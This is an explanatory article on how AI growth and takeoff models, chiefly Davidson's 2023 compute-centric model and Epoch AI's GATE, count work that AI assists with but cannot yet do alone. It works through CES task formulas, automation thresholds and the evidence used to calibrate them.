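# How AI growth and takeoff models count work that AI assists but cannot yet do alone

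## Tasks, automation and assistance in growth models

Growth models are systems of equations that describe how an economy's output grows. Economists and AI researchers use them to forecast how AI will affect production, and many of these models divide all the work in the economy into tasks, units of work such as translating a contract or inspecting a weld. Suppose a translator needs ten hours to translate a contract alone, but only six with a machine draft, which she has to read, correct and in places redo from scratch. The client would not accept the uncorrected draft, so the AI cannot yet do the task alone, but it has saved four hours of skilled labor. A modeler has to decide whether to count those four hours as labor from AI.

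Two of the best-known forecasts do not count AI's contribution to work that it can assist with but cannot yet do alone. One is the takeoff model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), by Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The other is the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which the research organisation Epoch AI released with the paper *GATE* (2025), by Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues. In both, AI adds no labor to a task until it can perform that task, and then it replaces human labor on the task one for one. For example, if work on a contract is treated as a single task, an AI that can only assist with it contributes nothing.

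### How tasks combine into output

A task-based model begins with a fixed range of tasks, usually numbered from 0 to 1. Forecasters of AI order them by difficulty, so that a low number means a task AI will manage early. Before any automation, the amount of task *i* that gets done, Xᵢ, equals the human labor that goes into it. A formula with constant elasticity of substitution (CES) then turns all the task amounts into total output Y:

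Y = A · (∫₀¹ Xᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Here A is the general level of productivity, and the substitution parameter ρ sets how far more of one task can make up for less of another. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), measures how readily producers shift between tasks when their relative price changes.

An example with two tasks shows what ρ does. Suppose contracts require translation and negotiation, with equal weight on each. Both amounts start at 1, so output also starts at 1. The table shows output as translation grows and negotiation stays fixed.

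| ρ | Translation rises tenfold | Translation rises without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | no ceiling |
| 0 (limiting case) | 3.16 | no ceiling |
| −0.5 | 2.31 | 4.00 |
| −0.65 | 2.13 | 2.90 |
| −2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

At ρ = 1 the tasks are perfect substitutes, and an economy could produce output from translation alone. When ρ is below zero, output has a ceiling that more translation cannot raise, and at ρ = −2 a tenfold increase in translation already brings output within one percent of it. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in a 2023 summary of Davidson's report, describes ρ = 0 as having no bottlenecks. This is slightly imprecise because, although output no longer has a ceiling, ten times the translation still yields only about three times the output.

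AI forecasters use negative values of ρ. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, and the default in GATE is −0.65, according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). That small difference lowers the ceiling in the example from 4 to 2.9. Neither value has strong evidence behind it. Davidson calls the evidence on bottlenecks only weakly relevant, and *GATE* lists its single, unchanging ρ among the model's limitations, since the way different kinds of work complement each other is probably more complex and will shift over time.

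### Bottlenecks, and the workers who move

A negative ρ means that the tasks not yet automated limit total output. Workers can ease that limit by moving to those tasks, and an example in Davidson's report shows by how much. Every task starts with one unit of labor, and AI then becomes able to perform half of them. The people who did that half move to the other half, which now gets two units of labor per task. AI would be used on the first half only if it at least matched human output per task, so every task runs at two units and output doubles.

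If the AI copies then multiply without limit and ρ is below zero, the automated half's term in the formula shrinks towards zero, and the human half alone sets the level of output. At ρ = −0.5, output rises by another factor of four, to eight times the starting point. In general, automating a share x of tasks raises output by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x) and at most 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ). At ρ = −0.5, the range is 1.25 to about 1.95 for 20% of tasks and 4 to 64 for 75%.

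These factors describe a one-time rise in the level of output in an economy without machinery. Davidson's full model reserves a fixed share of tasks for capital, and neither people nor AI can do those tasks. He makes what he calls a wild guess that unlimited AI able to do all cognitive work would then raise GDP only about sixfold until the capital stock grew.

If workers could not switch tasks, each human task in the example would keep its one unit of labor, and unlimited AI could achieve at most a fourfold gain instead of an eightfold one. *GATE* allows either full mobility or none. By default, workers move freely between tasks, an assumption the paper calls relatively aggressive. In the alternative, they can do only their original task, which it calls extremely conservative. Real labor markets lie somewhere between, but the model has no intermediate setting.

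Assistance also frees labor. The translator with four spare hours can take on another contract or spend them on negotiation, and those hours relieve a bottleneck just as a displaced worker's would. The transfer may even go more smoothly, because nobody has to change occupation. Davidson makes a related point about his assumption that workers move without delay, which he says matters less where AI automates part of a job and the same person does the rest. But in a model where AI labor begins only at automation, AI frees no hours before then.

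### More kinds of task, or more labor on the same ones

Once AI can perform some tasks, it can raise output in two ways. It can become capable of more tasks, which *GATE* calls the extensive margin, or its owners can run more copies on the tasks it already performs, which GATE calls the intensive margin. GATE measures the copies in "digital workers", each of which is enough computing to match one human worker's output on a given task. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Modeling Automation* has a related concept, "deepening", in which machines become more productive at tasks they already perform.

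In the CES formula, adding AI copies and automating more tasks have very different effects. In the economy with half its tasks automated and ρ = −0.5, more copies can raise output from 2 to 8 times its old level, after which further copies add almost nothing. Automating another quarter of the tasks raises that ceiling from 8 to 64. The results therefore depend heavily on the automated share, and on what a modeler requires of AI before counting a task as automated.

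In these models, an automated task is one on which AI labor can replace human labor one for one. The machine draft does not meet this definition, so it falls outside both the extensive margin and the intensive margin, which covers only tasks already automated. The translator's six hours are assisted labor, meaning human work that AI makes faster or better while a person still does, checks or repairs part of it. The threshold rule leaves out AI's contribution to such work. Under this rule, AI adds no labor to a task until it can perform the task, and from then on it can fully substitute for human labor.

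Because the threshold applies to each task separately, the economy as a whole need not change abruptly. With a continuum of tasks, the automated share can rise smoothly as AI systems improve, and in both models it does. The resulting curve counts only tasks AI can do outright, though it is easy to misread as a record of AI gradually helping more. At a point marked 20%, AI might be saving people half their time on the remaining 80% of tasks, or none of it, and the curve would look the same.

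Informal accounts often blur the distinction between automation and assistance. To explain how AI could speed up AI research, Astral Codex Ten supposes that programmers at OpenAI finish their software a little faster with Codex, a coding assistant, and that Codex therefore "does 1% of the work". The phrase is harmless in casual use, but in a task model it would mean that AI can do 1% of the tasks without the programmers. In the example, the programmers are still writing the software with Codex's help.

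### Where the rule comes from

Economists were using the threshold rule decades before Davidson's model and GATE. In *Workers, Machines and Economic Growth*, Zeira (1995) sought to explain why some countries are so much richer than others by modeling new technology as machines that replace workers in the same production jobs. The journal version, Zeira (1998), considered innovations that need less labor but more capital. It showed that only countries with high productivity find them worth adopting, so a machine can exist and go unused, and the gap between countries widens.

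Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, restate the model in the form that AI forecasters later adopted. Each unit of a task takes one unit of labor before the task is automated and one unit of capital afterward. In the simplest version, the tasks combine as in the ρ = 0 row of the table, and long-run growth in output per person equals g/(1 − α), where g is the growth of general productivity and α is the importance of the automated tasks. With g at 1% a year, raising α from a third to a half lifts growth from 1.5% to 2%. This version predicts that automation raises both growth and capital's share of income, but both stayed roughly level in the US as automation continued throughout the twentieth century.

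Acemoglu and Restrepo proposed one solution in 2016, a model in which research can automate old tasks or invent new ones for people to do. If the two keep pace, the automated share of tasks stays constant. Aghion and colleagues proposed another, making ρ negative so that the least productive tasks limit output. They describe a path on which a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated each year. Machines eventually do almost every task, yet labor still earns about two-thirds of GDP, because the few tasks left to people are essential and expensive while automated products have become cheap. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease.

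Aghion and colleagues write that their division between labor and capital is "stark to keep the model simple". They sketch, but do not pursue, an alternative in which people and machines produce every good together and automation raises the weight of the machines. That version could represent a translator working from a machine draft, although each good still becomes automated at a single moment. They present AI as the latest stage of a process that began with the spinning jenny. The jenny fits the threshold rule poorly, because it was a hand-powered machine that let one spinner work many spindles, which is closer to assistance than to replacement.

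### Which dates the models report

Forecasts built this way yield two kinds of date. The first is the year in which AI could automate a given share of tasks. Davidson reports when AI could readily automate 100% of cognitive tasks and how many years earlier it could automate 20%, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. Across 10,000 runs of the model with randomly drawn parameters, the median year for 100% is 2043 and the median gap is about three years, counting only the runs that reach full automation by 2100. A companion page, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, gives 2045 and 3.6 years. These differences are small compared with the spread of the runs, a tenth of which reach 100% before 2030 and a tenth of which do not reach it this century.

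In these milestones, "could" means that AI is capable of the work, given enough computing power to run it. Davidson's model does not include the delay before firms put AI to use.

The second kind of date is the year economic growth passes some rate, commonly 20% or 30% a year. Davidson's model produces a growth path, but he decided against measuring takeoff by growth because bottlenecks might prevent rapid GDP growth even while AI capabilities exploded. GATE reports both growth and the share of tasks automated. Potlogea and Ho found that in GATE's default run, growth can pass 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated, and 30% a year once roughly 50% to 70% are automated.

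The calendar years in those results deserve little trust. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call "far too aggressive to be plausible". When they added uncertain investors, weaker incentives for research and workers who cannot change tasks, growth fell to 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks. Epoch AI tells users to read the model's output as conditional on the assumptions, not as Epoch AI's own forecast.

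Assisted labor affects the two kinds of date differently. The extra contracts that translators finish are output, so counting them changes the growth path directly, but they don't add to the number of tasks AI can perform alone. Assistance can bring the 20% or 100% date forward only indirectly, by speeding up the people who improve AI or enlarging the economy that pays for the computing.

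## What Davidson's takeoff model counts as automated

In Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, a task counts as automated once AI can "readily" perform it. This means that organizations would find it profitable to do the engineering and rearrange their workflows around the AI, and that they could finish that work within a year if they made it a priority. Translating contracts would not count if a law firm had to spend three years reorganizing its files before AI could do it.

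Both conditions are about adoption, and the translator's machine draft meets them. It saves her four hours in ten, and she can start using it the same afternoon. But it does not "perform" the task, since she still has to read and repair the draft before a client will take it. A whole profession can therefore use a tool profitably every day while the task it helps with counts as not automated at all.

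### Which tasks, and how much each one weighs

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a workflow that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. This covers nearly all office work and much manual work. For example, a plumber is doing cognitive tasks when inspecting a leak, choosing a plan and deciding from second to second what to do next. Davidson weights each task by the wages people earned doing it in 2020.

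Popular accounts sometimes describe these tasks as jobs. For example, the Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes the start of takeoff as AI that can do 20% of all human jobs. But AI could reach 20% of tasks by doing a fifth of each person's job, without being able to do any whole job.

The tasks are also meant to be very small. Davidson's full report, the *Takeoff speeds report*, gives proofreading a document and writing a poem as coarse examples, but adds in a footnote that readers should think of the lowest-level subtasks instead. He reasons that at that level there is no need to consider AI that partially performs a task, because partial performance just means doing some subtasks and not others. This covers an AI that can do half the steps, but it is less clear that it covers one that does every step with occasional errors.

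In Davidson's model, AI can automate a task only if it can perform the task and there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. If people write a billion emails a day, AI systems have to be able to write more than a billion equally good ones. The computing power requirement rarely matters in practice. On Davidson's best guesses, by the time anyone could train AI to do every cognitive task, the world would have enough computing power to run about ten trillion copies of it.

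Davidson sets aside the cost of running the AI for a similar reason. At the time, a chip that did about 1e14 (100 trillion) operations a second rented for a dollar an hour. A standard estimate for the human brain is ten times that, so enough computing to match a brain cost roughly ten dollars an hour. In a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report*, he concedes that heavy demand could drive chip prices back up, and that the first AI able to do a valuable task may be very expensive to run. If so, he writes, it would be more meaningful to track when automation becomes profitable than when AI first becomes capable.

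Davidson also has doubts about the percentages. To measure them, someone would have to go through each person's tasks and make many arbitrary judgments about which ones AI could take over with limited engineering. New tasks also keep appearing, so AI that could do everything people did in 2020 might not be able to do everything they do later. Davidson grants that this last objection has some force. He suggests that a skeptic can treat the percentage as an arbitrary scale on which AI improves from today's systems to ones that can do everything.

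### From the size of a training run to a share of tasks

The model ties the share of tasks AI can perform to one quantity, the effective compute of the largest training run so far. Effective compute is the number of computing operations (FLOP) multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to those of 2020.

Davidson's best guess is that AI could perform all cognitive tasks after a training run of 1e36 effective FLOP, and 20% of them after a run of 1e32. The largest known run in mid-2022 used about 3e24. Davidson based the 1e36 figure on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated training requirements by analogy with biological systems. He raised her median tenfold because he was forecasting a more demanding kind of AI.

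The distance from 1e32 to 1e36 is the effective FLOP gap, here four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The evidence for four is weak, as Davidson acknowledges. Comparisons between language models of different sizes suggested a gap of about five orders of magnitude, and comparisons between brains of different sizes suggested about two. He considers anything from one to eight plausible.

A smooth curve called the automation function covers the rest of the range, and each task's threshold is a point on it. Each tenfold increase in compute unlocks more tasks than the last one did. Going from about 1% of tasks to 20% takes half as many tenfold increases as going from 20% to 100%, which puts the first percent at around 1e30.

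### What automation sets in motion

The model applies the same range of gains, from 1/(1−x) to 1/(1−x)³ when a share x of tasks is automated, to the economy and to research on AI software and computer chips. In a separate post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimates that AI research would run about 1.3 times as fast with 20% of its cognitive tasks automated and 1.8 times as fast with 40%. Both figures are just above the lower bounds of 1.25 and 1.67, so nearly all of the gain would come from people moving to the remaining tasks.

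A simplified version, without bottlenecks, shows how AI labor enters. The *Takeoff speeds report* writes the yearly input to software research as

R = L^(1−f) · C^f

where L is the number of human researchers, C is the computing power that runs AI on research tasks, and f is the share of tasks AI has automated. The growth rate of R is then (1−f) times the growth rate of L plus f times the growth rate of C. With effective compute growing at about 100% a year and human investment at 25%, AI adds more than people do only after f passes a quarter. For spending on chips, the crossover comes at about 45%. Davidson expects bottlenecks to push both figures somewhat higher.

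When f is zero, the formula reduces to R = L. A researcher who finishes her code in half the time with an AI assistant still counts as one unit of L, because the formula has no way for AI to raise L or make each unit count for more. People do most of the work when f is small, so that is when AI help with their work could matter most.

The full model has more inputs but no obvious place for AI assistance either. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists capital, labor, effective compute, a level of automation and a general level of productivity as inputs to each of goods production, hardware research and software research. Users could represent assistance as higher productivity, but they set the paths of labor and productivity in advance, and better AI does not change those paths.

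Investment accelerates at a point Davidson calls "wake-up", when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, work worth about $3 trillion a year. From then on, human labor and capital in hardware research grow by about 17% a year instead of 4%, and labor in software research by 25% instead of 20%. Companies also put a fast-rising share of the world's chips into the largest training run, until that share reaches a cap.

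Better software and chips make the next training run effectively larger, which lets AI pass more thresholds, and the newly automated tasks speed up research again. Growth in the wider economy also provides more money for computing. Research tasks have somewhat lower thresholds than tasks in the rest of the economy, so AI may already have automated 40% of research when it reaches 20% elsewhere. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, takeoff from 20% to 100% automation lasts 5 years with best-guess values and would last 14 without AI's contribution.

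### Where assistance gets in

These equations have no term for assistance, but assistance affects the model through the evidence Davidson used to set it up. To judge how much AI could already automate, he looked at what customers paid for AI. People earn about $50 trillion a year worldwide, so 1% of tasks would be worth about $500 billion. Estimates of the AI market ran from $10 billion to $100 billion, and Davidson concluded that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks.

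Those sales include products that help workers as well as products that replace them. A programmer's subscription to a coding assistant adds to the total just as an automated call center does, so the estimate counts some assistance as automation. It also values that assistance at its price, which may be far below its worth, since the translator might pay a few dollars for a draft that saves her four hours. Davidson notes that AI could add more to GDP than its market size, but says it would have to add about $500 billion a year to have automated 1% of tasks.

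Sales were so low in 2023 that neither problem threatened his conclusion. The method would become unreliable if sales of assistants grew large, because a modeler would count many tasks as automated while people were still doing them.

The 1% figure also shaped the forecasts. In the 10,000 random runs, Davidson redrew any set of parameters that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research. This excluded many combinations of a wide FLOP gap and a low requirement for full automation, which cut the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3 and the median takeoff from about five years to four.

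It also shaped the lower end of the automation function. Davidson thought the stretch from 1% to 20% of tasks was probably at least as wide as the stretch from 20% to 100%. But if full automation takes only 1e30 FLOP and each stretch spans four orders of magnitude, AI would automate the first 1% of tasks at 1e22 FLOP. Developers had already gone well beyond that without earning the revenue such automation would bring. Halving the lower stretch let Davidson keep fairly wide gaps without that contradiction.

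The main published criticism of the model concerns this curve. Suppose a forecaster learns that the hardest tasks need 1e39 FLOP rather than 1e36, but learns nothing new about the easiest fifth, which still need 1e32. The gap widens from four orders of magnitude to seven. The lower stretch is always half the gap, so it widens too, and the first tasks now need about 3e28 FLOP instead of 1e30. Wake-up comes roughly two and a half years earlier solely because of the curve's shape. The objection is sound, and it matters for assistance because the early part of the curve determines when AI first contributes anything.

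The critic also disputes Davidson's conclusion from the model that a slower takeoff means earlier full automation if the requirement for full automation stays the same. The conclusion holds when a user widens the gap and changes nothing else. But in reality, whatever slows the automation of later tasks might also make it harder for AI to substitute for researchers, and full automation could then come later.

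### The argument from partly automated jobs

Davidson comes closest to discussing assistance when he asks how hard it is to automate part of a job. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses the example of giving a presentation, which involves learning about the topic, planning the talk, writing it, checking it for errors and delivering it. An AI might be able to write the talk, but someone would first have to produce a plan in a format it can use.

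In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson adds that the tasks within a job depend on one another in messy ways, and that firms have organized work around one person who knows the full context. Businesses eventually reorganize so machines can take over part of the work, but this typically takes decades.

If takeoff lasts only a few years, there is no time for that, so AI that can readily take over a fifth of the work would have to be almost as capable as AI that can take over all of it. Davidson illustrates this with an example in which there are 100 low-level tasks and each job needs 90 of them. AI learns the tasks one at a time in random order, and a firm can hand over part of a job only when AI can do 80 of that job's 90 tasks. On average, this happens after AI has learned about 89 of the 100, so partial automation arrives shortly before full automation,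 and at about the same time in nearly every job.

Davidson gives this argument a weight of four out of five among his evidence on the FLOP gap, and it lowers his estimate of the gap. If full automation still requires 1e36 FLOP, narrowing the gap from four orders of magnitude to three raises the requirement for 20% automation from 1e32 to 1e33. The model then counts a fifth of the work as automated only once AI has ten times as much compute.

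The argument is persuasive about handing tasks over to AI, but much less so about assistance, because a worker who uses AI as a tool keeps the whole job and all of its context. The translator can correct a machine draft without her agency reorganizing first. So the difficulty that delays partial automation in the model may give people a reason to use AI as an assistant in the meantime, and the model leaves out what they gain from it.

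### Tools, new workflows and second attempts

The model counts existing software tools as automation. According to a footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report*, computers perform a small share of software research tasks from the start, representing the work developers pass to calculators and spreadsheets. Davidson keeps the share small because these tools cost so little compared with a developer's salary, and he says the share makes no material difference to the results.

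Spending on a tool is a reasonable guide to what slightly more of it would add, but a poor guide to what developers would lose if they had no spreadsheets, or no cheap AI assistant, at all.

One of Davidson's measures of progress could in principle count AI assistance. He defines cognitive output as the number of remote human workers it would take, without new AI, to match what people and AI produce together. He likes this measure because it avoids dividing the credit between people and AI. If a team of 500 with AI assistants did the work of 1,000, its output would be 1,000 by this definition. But the model calculates cognitive output as L^(1−f) · C^f, the same formula as before, which gives the team an output of 500 if no tasks are automated.

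Davidson also considers the objection that AI will create value through entirely new ways of working, not just by taking over old tasks. He suggests treating the extra value as more output on tasks AI has already automated, and raising ρ if the effect seems large. That works for a new service that AI runs by itself, but not for a new way of working in which people and unreliable AI share a task, because the modeler has no automated task to assign the gain to.

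The model does allow for unreliable AI when a machine checks the output. Davidson cites an OpenAI result on math problems, in which generating 100 solutions and picking the best improved performance as much as making the model 30 times larger. He therefore lets extra computing at the time of use make up for a smaller training run, which he thinks could lower the requirement for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude or more. This brings his best-guess date forward by about five years. A person who picks the best of several drafts does something similar, but her time and judgment have no comparable effect on the model's thresholds.

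Reliability also influences which tasks AI automates first. Davidson expects AI to do better where an answer is easier to verify than to produce, and where a poor result does little harm, as in drafting an email compared with driving. People can also check AI's work most easily under these conditions, so the tasks that AI automates early may be ones where it was already a useful assistant.

### The 2023 forecasts

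Davidson's model gave a median date of 2043 for AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks, while Cotra's framework implied 2053 with the same training requirements. In Davidson's best-guess comparison, about six years of the difference came from AI speeding up progress before it can do all cognitive tasks. The model counts this speedup only from tasks that AI has automated.

Davidson knew that many readers considered a median requirement of 1e36 too high. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* includes a second set of runs with a lower median requirement of about 1e31. In those runs, full automation moved to 2034, and the median time from 20% to 100% automation fell from about three years to 1.7. Davidson also assumed that algorithms for training such an AI double in efficiency every two and a half years, which he called conservative. He estimated that a faster rate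 would bring full automation two to five years closer.

Davidson lengthened the model's takeoff by about 30% to allow for delays in using AI and in moving workers. He also added roughly ten percentage points to the chance that takeoff lasts less than a year, mainly because AI might improve in a sudden jump. His own median stayed at three years. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guessed that actual deployment would take longer, about ten years to go from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, if AI remained under human control.

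In 2025, Davidson turned to models of AI research itself, but economists who consider very rapid growth still refer to his 2023 model. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, lists it among the benchmarks for its most extreme scenario, in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030.

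## How GATE switches AI labor on at a threshold

GATE models the world economy using Davidson's idea that each task has a threshold of effective compute. Its tasks cover all economically useful work, both physical and cognitive. A social planner, an imaginary decision-maker, divides each year's output among consumption, machinery, chips and research to make households as well off as possible over time. The planner also decides which tasks AI works on, subject to the threshold rule.

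### Humans plus digital workers

With Xᵢ again standing for the amount of task *i* that gets done, and f for the share of tasks AI can perform, the rule in *GATE* is:

Xᵢ = Lᵢ + Nᵢ if i ≤ f

Xᵢ = Lᵢ if i > f

Lᵢ is the number of people working on task i, and Nᵢ is the number of digital workers. For tasks up to f, one digital worker adds the same amount of labor as one person. For tasks beyond f, only people add labor, and a separate constraint prevents the planner from allocating any compute to them.

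Suppose translation is task 0.35, and there are 100 human translators and enough compute to run 900 digital ones. While f is 0.34, the economy gets 100 translators' worth of work, because in the model AI can't be used for translation at all, even for rough drafts. When f reaches 0.35, the digital translators can work too, and the total rises to 1,000 translators' worth.

The CES formula then combines all the tasks into one quantity of labor, X, which produces output together with the capital stock K. With the default settings,

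Y = A · X^0.65 · K^0.35

(The exponent 0.65 is unrelated to ρ, whose default is −0.65.) Doubling X raises output by 57% until the capital stock catches up. A user of Davidson's model could raise productivity by hand to represent AI assistance, but in GATE general productivity, A, is constant and AI affects output only through digital workers.

GATE also leaves AI assistance out of its model of AI research. The rate of software improvement depends on research spending and on how far software has already advanced, and the equation for chips has the same form. Doubling the spending speeds up improvement by about 10%. The equations do not separate spending on people from spending on AI, so a research dollar buys no more improvement when researchers have AI assistants, or even when AI replaces them.

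### From computing to a share of tasks

GATE's automation function has three pieces. Let C be the effective compute behind the best AI system, T the amount needed to automate everything, f₀ the share of tasks automated at the start, and G the width of the gap in orders of magnitude. Then:

f = f₀ if C is below T/10^G

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) · (G − log₁₀(T/C)) / G if C is between T/10^G and T

f = 1 if C is above T

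If the number of tasks automated in GATE is plotted against compute on a logarithmic scale, the line is flat, then rises at a constant slope, then is flat again. Along the rising section, every tenfold increase in compute automates the same number of additional tasks, whereas Davidson's curve gets steeper as it rises.

By default, T is 10^36.5 effective FLOP, taken from the same Cotra report that Davidson used, and f₀ is 10%. Users set G indirectly, as a fraction of the distance between the largest training run at the start of 2025 and T. That run used about 5×10^25 FLOP, or 10^25.7, so the distance is 10.8 orders of magnitude. The fraction is 0.52 in a heading in the paper's appendix, but 0.55 in the appendix's parameter table, in Epoch AI's documentation and in the argument for the number.

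G is therefore 0.55 × 10.8, or 5.94, and the ramp begins at 10^(36.5 − 5.94), or about 10^30.6. Going from 10% to 30% of tasks covers two-ninths of the ramp, or another 1.3 orders of magnitude, so AI can perform 30% of tasks at about 10^31.9. The table repeats this calculation for the ends of the range that GATE's developers consider plausible and for the stray 0.52.

| Gap fraction | New tasks begin at | 30% of tasks | 50% of tasks |
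|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 10^32.2 | 10^33.1 | 10^34.1 |
| 0.52 | 10^30.9 | 10^32.1 | 10^33.4 |
| 0.55 (default) | 10^30.6 | 10^31.9 | 10^33.2 |
| 0.80 | 10^27.9 | 10^29.8 | 10^31.7 |

The typo has little effect, but the choice between 0.40 and 0.80 moves the 30% mark by more than three orders of magnitude. The definition of the gap is also inconsistent. The appendix measures it from the point where AI can do 20% of tasks, while the automation function measures it from the point where the share first rises above 10%. Under the appendix's definition, the ramp would begin at about 10^29.8 and reach 30% at 10^31.3.

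Epoch AI does not appear to have revised any of this since 2025. Its documentation still gave the same rule and defaults in late November 2026, and its January 2026 impact report lists GATE among its 2025 releases.

### Longer runs on harder tasks

The C in the automation function is somewhat larger than the training run because, as in Davidson's model, extra runtime compute can make up for a smaller training run. By default, a 100-fold increase in runtime compute is equivalent to a 10-fold increase in training compute. This substitution is capped at a 100,000-fold increase in runtime compute, which is equivalent to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute. A training run of about 10^28.1 is therefore enough to start the ramp, and one of about 10^29.4 is enough to automate 30% of tasks.

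Work done this way is expensive. Each task needs a minimum amount of computing, which for the task at the 30% mark is about 5×10^17 operations a year per digital worker. The Nvidia H100, the paper's benchmark chip, costs about $30,000 and performs roughly 3×10^22 operations a year. When AI first becomes able to do the task, it needs the full 100,000 times the minimum, so one chip supplies about 0.6 of a worker. By the time training runs have grown another 300-fold, AI needs only the minimum, and the same chip supplies 60,000 workers.

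The switch is less abrupt than the two-line rule suggests, because AI labor on a newly automated task can start out costly and scarce. But only its price changes gradually, since even the first, most expensive digital worker does the task alone and as well as a person. The paper's examples of using extra computing are a chess engine that searches more moves and a language model that produces many answers for a program to check. As in Davidson's model, human checking cannot replace the extra computing.

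Even with the extra computing, the automated share stays at 10% until training runs have grown more than 200-fold from their level at the beginning of 2025. During that time, better AI makes digital workers cheaper on the easiest tenth of tasks and has no effect on the rest.

### Where the starting 10% comes from

GATE needs some tasks to be automated at the start because otherwise running an AI system would have no economic value. It sets this starting share at about 10% of tasks. That is the share at which the model's planner would choose to spend 0.1% of world output on computing, which is GATE's estimate of what the world was spending by the 2000s.

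Like Davidson's estimate from AI sales, this calculation includes spending on tools that only assist people. Accountants' spreadsheets and architects' drawing programs use computing, but people still operate them. In GATE, computing that is not training AI can contribute to production only by replacing people on automated tasks, so the calculation treats all the spending as if it had bought replacements.

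The second piece of evidence is a 2019 study in which Acemoglu and Restrepo found a net change of about 10% in the "task content" of US production between 1987 and 2017. They inferred this from labor's share of income, productivity in different sectors and the movement of workers between them. The method is better suited to detecting the replacement of workers, since a tool that raised their productivity and pay in proportion would not change labor's share. But a change over thirty years is different from the share of tasks automated by 2017, and the two 10% figures may match by coincidence.

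The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed the model in a podcast episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Benzell said he had no idea where the 10% came from, and Fradkin suggested calculators. Fradkin also unintentionally illustrated why the number is hard to determine. He called transcribing the podcast a solved task, then corrected himself because he still sometimes edits the machine's transcript. A modeler using the threshold rule would have to count that task as either fully automated or not automated at all.

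Ege Erdil, who initiated GATE, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI has automated a very small share of the economy. This need not contradict the model's 10% starting value, which stands for computing in general and which the paper calls a latent variable, meaning one that nobody observes directly. The starting value is therefore not a measurement of what AI could do in 2025.

The results do not depend heavily on the 10% figure. The developers allow a range of 5% to 20%, which moves the 30% mark only between 10^32.1 and 10^31.3. If half of the 10% were really assistance, GATE would reach 30% about 0.2 orders of magnitude too early.

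### Exposure is time saved

The gap fraction matters more, and the evidence for it also mixes assistance with automation. GATE's developers drew on several sources that expect AI to affect a substantial part of the economy within a decade. On current trends, training runs would reach about 10^30.5 FLOP by then, so the developers put the start of the ramp there. Their sources included Davidson and *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a study of "exposure" to language models.

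Eloundou and colleagues used O*NET, a US database that breaks 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. Human annotators and the language model GPT-4 judged whether each task was exposed. A task counted as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, would at least halve the time a person needs to do it at the same quality. The translator's machine draft saves four hours in ten, so the translation would not quite count as exposed.

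By this measure, about 15% of US tasks are exposed to a language model alone, and between 47% and 56% are exposed to one with additional software. Eloundou and colleagues use exposure as a proxy for economic impact "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects", and they don't predict when the software will arrive. They also expect people to stay involved in much of this work, since language models alone may remain unreliable for various tasks. One remedy they describe is a workflow that keeps a human in it. GitHub Copilot, for example, proposes code that a programmer accepts or rejects.

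Exposure is therefore much closer to assisted labor than to automation as GATE defines it. A task can be exposed while a person still does half of it. If exposure comes before full automation, as seems likely, using it to date automation puts the start of the ramp too early.

It is hard to say how much this matters, because the developers call their evidence weak and do not weight one source against another. Their low estimate of the gap fraction, 0.40, comes from AI researchers who expect two orders of magnitude of compute to take AI from insignificance to automating half the economy. With that figure as the default, AI would need 1.3 orders of magnitude more compute to reach 30% of tasks. Assistance may therefore make GATE's dates earlier through the calibration, even though it does not appear in the production equations.

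### One constant for how people and AI work together

Before GATE's release, the economist Ben Golub reviewed the paper for Epoch AI. He praised it and recommended publication, but his main reservation about its predictions was that it represents the relationship between human and AI labor with a single constant, ρ. He argued that this relationship will change as AI improves. AI that handles routine work may at first make experienced professionals more valuable, and later supervise or replace them. He suspected that many of the model's qualitative predictions would not hold if ρ changed over time or differed across the economy.

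Benzell and Fradkin also object to the constant, but because it implies that every pair of tasks is equally easy to substitute. A modeler therefore has to believe that one number covers both trimming hedges and driving a bus. Fradkin added that macroeconomists make this assumption all the time.

The paper's limitations section largely concedes Golub's point and cites the work by Ide and Talamàs that he recommended. But letting ρ change would not by itself bring assistance into the model, because ρ applies between tasks and assistance happens within a single task. A modeler would have to change the threshold rule to count the translator's four hours.

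A footnote in *GATE* considers doing so. Its developers could have modeled AI as becoming a gradually better substitute for people within each task, they write, and this "would produce similar predictions". They report no simulation of the alternative, but a small calculation gives an idea of how similar it would be. Replace the two-line rule with

Xᵢ = (0.6 · Lᵢ^r + 0.4 · Nᵢ^r)^(1/r)

where r does within a task what ρ does between tasks, and r = 1 means perfect substitutes. Since digital workers can become very cheap, let there be as many of them as anyone could use. The table shows how much one person then gets done, compared with 1 for a person working alone.

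| r | Output of one person with unlimited AI |
|---|---|
| −2 | 1.29 |
| −1 | 1.67 |
| −0.5 | 2.78 |
| −0.25 | 7.72 |
| 0 or higher | no ceiling |

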